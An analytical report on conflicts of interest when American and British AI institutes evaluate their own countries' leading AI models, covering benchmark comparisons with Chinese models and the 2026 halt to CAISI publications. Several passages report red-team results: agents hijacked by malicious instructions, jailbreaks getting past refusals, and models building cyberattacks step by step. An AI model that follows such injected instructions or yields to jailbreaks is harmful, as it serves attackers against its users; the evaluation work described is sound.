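# Conflicts of interest when a national institute assesses its own country's leading AI firms

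## What the conflict is and where it can affect a result

Several governments now run institutes that test advanced AI models. The best known are the American and British institutes, both announced in November 2023. Institute staff measure whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and developers often let them test a model before its public release. The institutes report their findings to the developer and the government, and sometimes publish them.

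The institute tests some firms that its own government relies on for economic growth or for its position against rival states. This gives the government a reason to prefer good news about those firms. The government also funds the institute, appoints its director and can decide what it publishes.

### From access to report

A test starts with an agreement between the institute and the firm. *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (Reich, 2025) describes the American agreements, which settled how evaluators would get access to a model and when they would share their findings. Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the American institute from April 2024 to January 2025. Signing also benefited the firms, which could say they were not assessing themselves, and an outside test might limit their liability after an accident. In May 2026 the institute, CAISI, announced new agreements with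 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had done more than 40 evaluations so far, including some of unreleased models.

The developer then hands over the model, often with reduced safeguards or none. Safeguards are the training and filters that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests. Without them, evaluators can measure what the model can do if someone gets past the refusals. The evaluators choose which dangers to examine, then write and run the tasks. In one design described by the AI Safety Institute (the British body's name until February 2025), people with limited skills attempt a potentially harmful task, and the evaluators measure whether the model helps them do better. In other tests the model works alone, for instance on a simulated network. Someone has to decide how many attempts it gets, which tools it may use and what success rate counts as worrying.

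The developer can use the results to fix its model. According to an article for the think tank CEPA, the British evaluators found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and none remained when the model was released in 2025. The article's author held a Google policy fellowship.

Publication is the last stage, and the AI Safety Institute said it aimed to publish only a selection of its results, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material. It also said it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. Neither the British nor the American institute certifies models as safe, but Reich and his colleagues worried that people would take a completed test as an endorsement.

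### Who controls the institutes

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025, and became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when "Super Intelligence" was added to its title. It works through voluntary agreements and cannot force firms to give it access. Tom's Hardware noted in May 2026 that it also lacked permanent legal standing (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). Control has been moving towards the White House. In October 2026, CNA relayed a report that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

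The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, when Andy Burnham abolished the science ministry in July 2026. It has no power to compel access, which the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists as one of ten gaps in the British framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that 17 days passed before access resumed.

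China is harder to describe because no single body matches the other two. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found a Chinese AI Safety Network with little apparent government involvement, while CEPA counts China among the countries that have since set up an institute. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy, does test models. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is also responsible for developing China's AI industry. Legal power over developers lies mainly with a different agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, and providers of many public chatbots must register with it. The power to compel access also matters less when a developer publishes an open-weight model, as Chinese firms increasingly do, because anybody can download the trained parameters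 and test them without asking.

### Three different problems

A conflict of interest exists when an assessor, or the body that controls it, gains from one result rather than another, even if this does not change the result. A finding is lenient if it is more favourable than the same evidence would have earned a firm in which the assessor had no stake. Showing leniency therefore requires a comparison, not just knowledge of who employs the assessor.

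The institution itself may have the conflict. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST tells CAISI to evaluate American and "adversary" systems, but also to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure American dominance of international standards. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the centre in 2025, he said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation (FedScoop, *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*). An official there who documents a grave flaw in an American model gives foreign regulators an argument for rules that the centre is told to resist.

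Britain has a milder version of this conflict. The Cabinet Office houses UK AISI and also helps govern the Sovereign AI Fund, a £500 million state fund that invests in domestic firms, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* A government can properly want both growth and safety, but it is difficult for the same ministers to answer for both.

The size of a government's stake in AI depends on what is counted. The Commons committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. That money would come from using AI, much of which may be American, so it gives ministers more of a stake in the technology than in any British developer. The £500 million fund is far smaller but gives the state a more direct interest in British developers, since it gains when the firms in the fund do well. CEPA adds that British technology start-ups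 raised over $14.5 billion in venture capital in the first part of 2026, more than all other major European markets combined, and a government might well hesitate to unsettle those investors. The US government's stake is as much strategic as economic, and the White House speaks of "continued U.S. leadership". None of these figures measures how much a stake affects a test result.

A staff member has a personal conflict if they own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. This is a real risk because many people with the right skills have worked at the firms and may return. It is also the easiest of the three conflicts to address. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that private auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods before anyone moves between a developer and an auditor in either direction. A government's own conflict is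 harder to address because it cannot sell its interest in the national economy.

The case of Collin Burns involved both kinds of conflict. Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up equity in Anthropic to become CAISI's director in April 2026, which dealt with his financial interest. The White House removed him four days into the job. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Washington Post*, attributed his removal to concern about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in open dispute. Here the government's interest seems to have run against a home firm. A conflict of interest can make an assessment too harsh as well as too generous.

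Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. The pressure comes from the firms, through lobbying, jobs or control of information, whereas a government with a national champion (a home firm that it treats as strategically important) may put pressure on its own institute without any prompting. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI is a regulator, so the term fits them loosely, but evaluators do depend on the firms they assess. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing and what the public sees. Araujo and colleagues had already reported criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. However, a firm's support for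 an institute is poor evidence of capture. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, but a firm that expects to do well in testing has good reason to want a tester that others believe.

### Where pressure can act

Pressure can affect a result through the choice of what to test, the test conditions and pass mark, the wording, and publication.

No institute can test everything, and CAISI has a budget of only $10 million a year. Its mission includes looking for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, with no matching task for American ones. There are defensible security reasons for this. But if CAISI looks for these problems only in foreign systems, it will find them only there, even if every report is accurate. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also substantially influence the timing and scope of any assessment that needs non-public information.

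The conditions of a test can determine its score. Evaluators who leave a model's safeguards on, or allow it two attempts instead of twenty, will usually record less danger. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by the Associated Press for *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. Older methods checked only that the booking was correct, so they passed agents that had made a huge mistake along the way. The Commons committee found that Britain has no agreed definition of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds, which leaves evaluators to set the pass mark themselves, possibly after seeing the scores.

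A conflict of interest can affect how an institute words a result, even if everything it writes is true. If a model completes a simulated attack in three runs out of ten, the institute could accurately write that it "cannot do so reliably" or that it "succeeds in almost a third of attempts", and a minister would react differently to each. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute CAISI's findings, though the article gives no instance of this happening.

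At the publication stage, the worry is selective publication, where an institute releases some results and withholds others because of what they show or whom they concern. Delay can have a similar effect in a field where a model is out of date within months. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated. Because the model was Chinese, the delay shielded no American developer from criticism. Still, an outsider cannot tell from one late report whether indecision or favouritism caused the delay. In June 2026 officials went further and told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, as Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security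 Concerns Grow*.

Outsiders can detect some effects of the conflict more easily than others. Anyone with the skill and computing power can repeat a test on an open-weight model and show that the pass mark was generous, but outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model. If the institute never ran a test, they have no record of it to examine.

### What pulls the other way

Governments also have strong reasons to want the truth. If a home firm's model makes it easier to attack a power grid or culture a pathogen, the firm's own country could easily be harmed. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments need to understand the technology better to make effective policy, and that only they have the secret knowledge some tests require. Reich expected the American institute to survive a change of president because both administrations would want to know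 about biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks.

A government's own need for accurate results should discourage anyone from rigging the test, but it gives weaker protection against the public report being softened or withheld. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, so officials can receive a frank report in private while the public gets a softer one or none.

Concern for its reputation gives an institute a reason not to flatter a home firm. An institute without legal powers relies mainly on its credibility, and once outsiders catch it flattering a firm, its praise becomes worthless to that firm too. CEPA reports that UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is evidence against flattery. However, most leading developers are foreign to Britain, so that record is weak evidence of how the institute would treat a leading British firm.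 Reputation also deters flattery only if outsiders can detect it, and an institute that depends on voluntary access must protect its reputation with developers as well.

### Why other countries should care

Firms based in the United States and China develop most frontier models, so the governments best placed to examine these models also have the most at stake in them. Other countries have few places to get a second opinion. In August 2026 the British AI minister told Reuters that Britain was the only country besides the United States with pre-release access to almost every frontier model made by Western companies (Sandle, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*). The White House interrupted Britain's access a month later.

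If governments created an international AI agency without laboratories of its own, it would have to work from national institutes' reports and decide when to give a report less weight because of who produced it. No such agency exists, but there is an international network, launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now named the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten founding members, which did not include China, were the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia.

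The members mainly share methods. For example, they have published, through NIST, a list of key practices and open questions in measurement. Shared methods make it easier to compare two institutes' results and harder for either institute to defend an unusual pass mark. They don't help when an institute never runs a test or its government withholds a report. The network has no standing arrangement for joint assessments, although the American and British institutes assessed one Chinese model, Kimi K3, together in 2026 and published within days.

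Regulators of aircraft and cars faced the same conflict long before AI testing began, and the same questions apply to their cases. What did the government stand to gain or lose from the result? Did the pressure affect the choice of what to test, the test conditions and pass mark, the wording of the report, or its publication? How did the finding compare with what a foreign firm would have received on the same evidence? Did outsiders accept the report or check it for themselves?

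## American tests of Chinese models against American ones

CAISI tests Chinese models alongside American ones and publishes the scores, so outsiders can look for signs that it treats the two differently. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told it to evaluate Chinese models. A former State Department official, writing in Just Security, counts five CAISI reports on them since January 2025.

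The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, can also keep foreign technology off the American market. The same official proposes using test results to decide which Chinese models American firms may host. American developers would gain from such limits, so a harsh report on a Chinese rival could help them as much as a lenient report on their own models.

### What CAISI reported

In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

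The gaps in security were wider. CAISI built agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, on DeepSeek's most secure model. These agents were 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

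In a later, shorter report in December, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on nine benchmarks alongside those of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6. It concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI's announcement contains no statement by a minister.

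| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate from a subset) |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| PortBench | Software | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
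| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall ability, in points | All five | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model that the Beijing firm Z.ai released in June 2026 with GPT-5.5, V4, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and equal in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. On PortBench, which tests translating software between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. All five models scored 95% or more in mathematics. Neither the report nor its announcement quotes a minister.

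The American and British institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and covered only cyber abilities. In one test, ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

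That announcement has no ministerial quotation either. But Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot had obtained advanced chips, partly through Thailand, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 by training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. The joint assessment tested neither claim.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

A raw score mixes up how able a model is with how hard its tasks were. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, separates the two. CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

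p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures. For the V4 report, that record covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. The method can estimate the ability of a model that took only some of the tests, because other models' results show how hard those tests were.

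CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply by ten the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 100 points ahead has a 64% chance of solving it. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

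The lag in months is the time since American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. The estimate depends partly on the method, because developers release models every few weeks or months and there is seldom an American model with exactly the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, lists three methods. An analyst can use the next American model above the Chinese one or the next one below, which will over- or underestimate the lag, or fit a smooth line through each country's best models and compare the lines. CAISI names GPT-5 as V4's nearest equivalent and also fits the lines.

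The formula gives each model a single ability level for all kinds of task, which describes V4 poorly. V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but scores no better than GPT-5.4 mini in cybersecurity, so its overall position depends heavily on the mix of tests.

### Choices that could favour American models

Most of V4's deficit comes from three of the nine benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the other six. Outsiders cannot freely get the questions for ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set or for PortBench, which CAISI wrote. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test it listed, so it could count for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

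Keeping test questions secret helps because public ones can end up in a model's training data, and the model then scores well without having the skill. An institute could also choose secret tests that suit its home firms, but the American scores suggest that this did not happen here. GPT-5.4 mini did about as badly as V4 on PortBench and the cyber test, and about as well on the public software test. These harder tests seem to separate strong models from weak ones whatever their nationality, though one small American model is weak evidence. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, but its announcement cites no public record of that commitment, so readers have to take it on trust. DeepSeek had its own reasons to choose flattering tests and offered no better guarantee.

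CAISI compared V4's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. It excluded any that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge. This rule favoured the American side, because V4 would probably have looked far cheaper against one of the expensive leading models. The comparison is still sensible for a buyer who needs V4's level of ability, and V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. However, CAISI does not say how much worse or more expensive counts as "significantly", and a slightly different threshold might have let in another model.

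CAISI's treatment of safeguards is harder to judge. To measure ability for the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI had the filters around Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 disabled, but left the trained refusals in place in every model. With the filters on, the American models might have failed cyber tasks they could do. GLM-5.2 had no filters to disable, because CAISI downloaded it and ran it on its own servers. A high cyber score is also a sign of risk, so disabling the filters did not simply make American firms look better.

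For the safety tests, CAISI used American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and Chinese models with no filters added. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 would run it that way, but a customer of Z.ai's own service might get more protection. CAISI did not test that service and acknowledges that the results could differ, especially on safeguards. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 appear at their most capable in one part of the report and at their best protected in another, a combination no ordinary customer can get. CAISI has a sound reason for each setting, but a reader who combines the two sets of results will overrate the American models.

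The choice of what to test was more one-sided. In 2025 CAISI measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. A test built from Chinese government talking points cannot detect a slant towards anyone else's views. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, pointed out that the four American models tested did not include xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language.

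### Other estimates of the lag

Other organisations' estimates are a useful check on the eight-month figure if they measure the same thing. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into its own index. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyber capabilities.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on V4 | Chinese and American models, five fields | about 8 |
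| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American models, four fields | about 6 |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | Chinese and American models, cyber only | about 4 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models and the most capable models, average | 3 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 and earlier closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 |

Epoch's seven-month figure is the closest match to CAISI's, since it also compares the two countries across many skills, but it is an average over several years and does not measure V4 specifically. Epoch's three-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is not a comparison between countries, because some open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, are American. UK AISI also compares open models with closed ones, but the recent open models it names are both Chinese, so its result overlaps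 with CAISI's on cyber, where the two institutes roughly agree.

Eight months is therefore towards the high end of these estimates, though well within Epoch's range. CAISI's choice of tests may have added a month or two to the gap but is unlikely to have created it. Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind.

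People also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, contrasted it with the roughly constant gap in an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". But in its text, CAISI describes a lead of roughly eight months and does not claim that it is growing. The two charts may not conflict, because a constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in points when progress speeds up.

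More recent results suggest that the gap has narrowed. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber through most of 2025, and its latest range is 4 to 7 months. CAISI's overall figure fell from eight months in May 2026 to about six in July. Part of that fall may come from a change in the tests, since V4 had done badly on abstract reasoning and the GLM-5.2 report lists no test of it.

The ranking can reverse when the test changes. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the visible part of a website (front-end coding) in tests by Arena, which ranks models by having people choose between two models' answers. People may well prefer the web pages Kimi K3 builds even though it lags at breaking into a browser. Chris McGuire of the think tank CFR read the joint assessment as putting the model about six months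 behind on cyber.

### Evidence against bias

CAISI has published results that help Chinese developers. Its report on GLM-5.2 called the model probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even under a jailbreak, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks step by step as an agent. It answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested. An institute that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI could have left much of this out.

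CAISI's finding on cost also changed. In 2025 it found that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best for similar work, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was usually cheaper than its closest American competitor.

CAISI also took care to run the Chinese models properly. It used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own score for V4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GLM-5.2, it reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks and used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. This is good evidence that CAISI did not handicap the models through careless or hostile setup, but its choice of benchmarks could still have suited one side.

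British co-authorship of the Kimi K3 assessment gives some protection against a purely American slant, because UK AISI could have objected to an unfair test. Britain has no leading developer of its own to protect in this comparison, though UK AISI depends on American firms for voluntary access to their models. The protection is also limited because the work was narrow. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2's score on that benchmark was 21% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one, and the joint assessment does not explain the difference. A difference of that size is small compared with the gap between Kimi K3 and the strongest American models, but it could change the order of two models with similar scores.

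### What officials made of the results

DeepSeek's models did trail the American ones in the September 2025 report, so Lutnick's claim had a basis. But he went well beyond the evidence, because tests of one Chinese company's models cannot show that relying on "foreign AI" is dangerous. A French or Korean model might have done well on the same security tests. MeriTalk quoted him alongside the report's disclaimers. CAISI had called its results preliminary, warned that its measurements were "known to have methodological limitations" and said that including a model did not assert its superiority "on any specific task or in general".

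Lutnick's statement was also the second paragraph of the institute's own press release, so readers saw his verdict before most of the findings. He repeated the message on X and thanked the president for the AI Action Plan, according to *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* in Tom's Hardware. None of this changed a score, but it tied the institute's name to a political claim, which gives foreign readers a reason to doubt the scores too.

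Some critics have separated the findings from their political use. David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, replied to a post by Lutnick by arguing for light regulation. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the AI critic Gary Marcus attacked that argument but wrote that he did not doubt "the CAISI report per se". He objected to how the report was used, so more careful testing would not have answered his objection. The 2026 announcements are drier and contain no ministerial boasts, which makes their findings easier to judge on their merits.

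### Missing and delayed results

An accurate report can still mislead if its publisher leaves out some of the results. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Lutnick in August 2026 that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The reports on V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such results. In its December 2025 report, CAISI had published that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. Leaving such results out spares Chinese developers embarrassment, which is the opposite of what one would expect if CAISI favoured American firms. Both July reports also came out after officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

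The months-long delay to CAISI's early DeepSeek-R1 results is more awkward for the American side. The former State Department official who described it in Just Security blames indecision by the Commerce Department's leaders, which is plausible because DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. His first-hand account deserves some weight, but it is a single account, and he is arguing for more tests of Chinese models. He also overstates at least one finding when he writes that alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is deepening with every new Chinese model. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking about as censored in Chinese as an earlier DeepSeek model, and relatively uncensored in English.

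If he is right about the delay, it changed the comparison the public saw. CAISI's first public report on DeepSeek came out more than eight months after R1's release. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores 139 and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scores 141. GPT-5, which CAISI used for comparison in September, scores 150, while the two newer DeepSeek models in that report score only 142 and 139. In February 2025 CAISI would probably have had to describe a close race, but by September, without anyone having altered a score, Lutnick could say that American AI dominated.

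## The halt to American reports on American models

CAISI has published full reports on American models, but only under President Biden, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024, it and its British counterpart published their test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives the main findings. The technical report, US AISI (2024), has more than 40 pages on subjects including cyber attacks, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. The American team used a language model to grade the answers in the safeguard tests and printed the grading instructions in an appendix, so outsiders could check whether the grading was generous.

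The findings were unflattering. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, a commentary from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, drew attention to "significant shortcomings" in the results on biology and safeguards. Such a group has its own reasons to stress bad news, but this bad news came from a government report on a leading American firm. The public had to wait four weeks for that report, which the institutes published on 19 November after Anthropic released the model on 22 October.

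Longterm Wiki's *NIST*, a catalogue of the agency's publications, lists one more test of this kind, on OpenAI's o1. On 4 June 2026, NIST's news list showed two joint tests from late 2024 and no later assessment devoted to an American model. Since then, American models had appeared mainly for comparison in reports on Chinese models. The gap therefore began about a year and a half before officials told CAISI to stop publishing. It coincides with the change of president, but two reports are too few to show that CAISI would otherwise have kept publishing them.

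### From April to November 2026

After the White House removed Collin Burns in April, Chris Fall became CAISI's director. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could now test models from five leading developers before release, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* pointed out. CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements, from August 2024, to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

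White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article in Hindustan Times. Removing it can't have kept the agreements secret, because CAISI had already e-mailed the text and the press had covered it.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, summarised it in a letter to two senior officials. The order directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

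A week later, the *Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Some of the sources saw the instruction as a turf dispute. Officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over that work. Such a dispute would explain the halt even if nobody wanted to hide a particular result.

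In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News, so outsiders could not check which tests the framework called for or what it said about publishing results.

Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It answers to the president and his chief of staff, and one of its stated aims is to keep America ahead. Clayton said it had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on how the federal government should respond, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar*.

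In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits the October report that the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. The AP article does not identify the office, which may or may not be Clayton's. Some people quoted in the article hoped that being closer to the president would bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. But an informal arrangement leaves outsiders with no document showing who may change or withhold a finding.

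### What stopped and what continued

The Associated Press wrote that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. The public record looks like this:

| Activity | Before the June instruction | June to late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports devoted to an American model | Two, both on tests from 2024 | None apparent |
| Reports on Chinese models | Three | Two, both in July |
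| Guidance on how to test | Several documents | A draft in November |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May | Still under way in July |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the information about testing in July to two people familiar with CAISI's work. The figure of 40 is CAISI's own count of the evaluations it had completed. By then it had published five reports on particular models. The two numbers don't give a publication rate, because one report can draw on several evaluations, but they are consistent with many unpublished results on American models.

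CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after the instruction, so either the halt had exceptions or officials had relaxed it. On 24 November NIST still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment as the only news item on CAISI's home page. The same day, CAISI released draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. Uplift is the amount a model adds to what a person could do without it. CAISI was therefore still publishing advice on measuring danger while its measurements of American models stayed private.

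A report on an American model could have escaped notice, since the home page does not list everything (the Kimi K3 assessment is missing, for example). But a new government report criticising a leading American model would have attracted attention, and the Associated Press was still writing about the lack of reports in November.

The June instruction therefore seems to have changed less than the news coverage implied. CAISI had published nothing devoted to an American model since the 2024 tests, and it went on to publish two reports on Chinese ones. But the instruction turned a gap that might have closed by itself into a policy. The new agreements gave CAISI more American models to test, and a month later officials told it not to publish what it found.

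### The security argument

The White House has said little in public about its reasons. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the *Journal* that the whole administration was working closely together, and in November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. Outsiders have to infer the argument for secrecy from the executive order and the aims of its supporters. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, wanted testing to give more weight to security after the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks.

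The argument against publishing has some merit. If a report shows that one model is unusually good at breaking into networks, criminals will know which model to use and foreign spies will know which one to steal. Details of the tests could help a developer train a model to pass them. If the NSA helps design a test, the questions might also reveal which software weaknesses the agency knows about. These dangers are greatest for unreleased models, because outsiders can't yet discover their abilities for themselves.

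Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required discretion and secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and argued that officials should publicly explain such consequential decisions. His objection is strongest for findings with little military value, because an attacker learns much less from the news that a chatbot leaks personal data than from a working attack on a power company.

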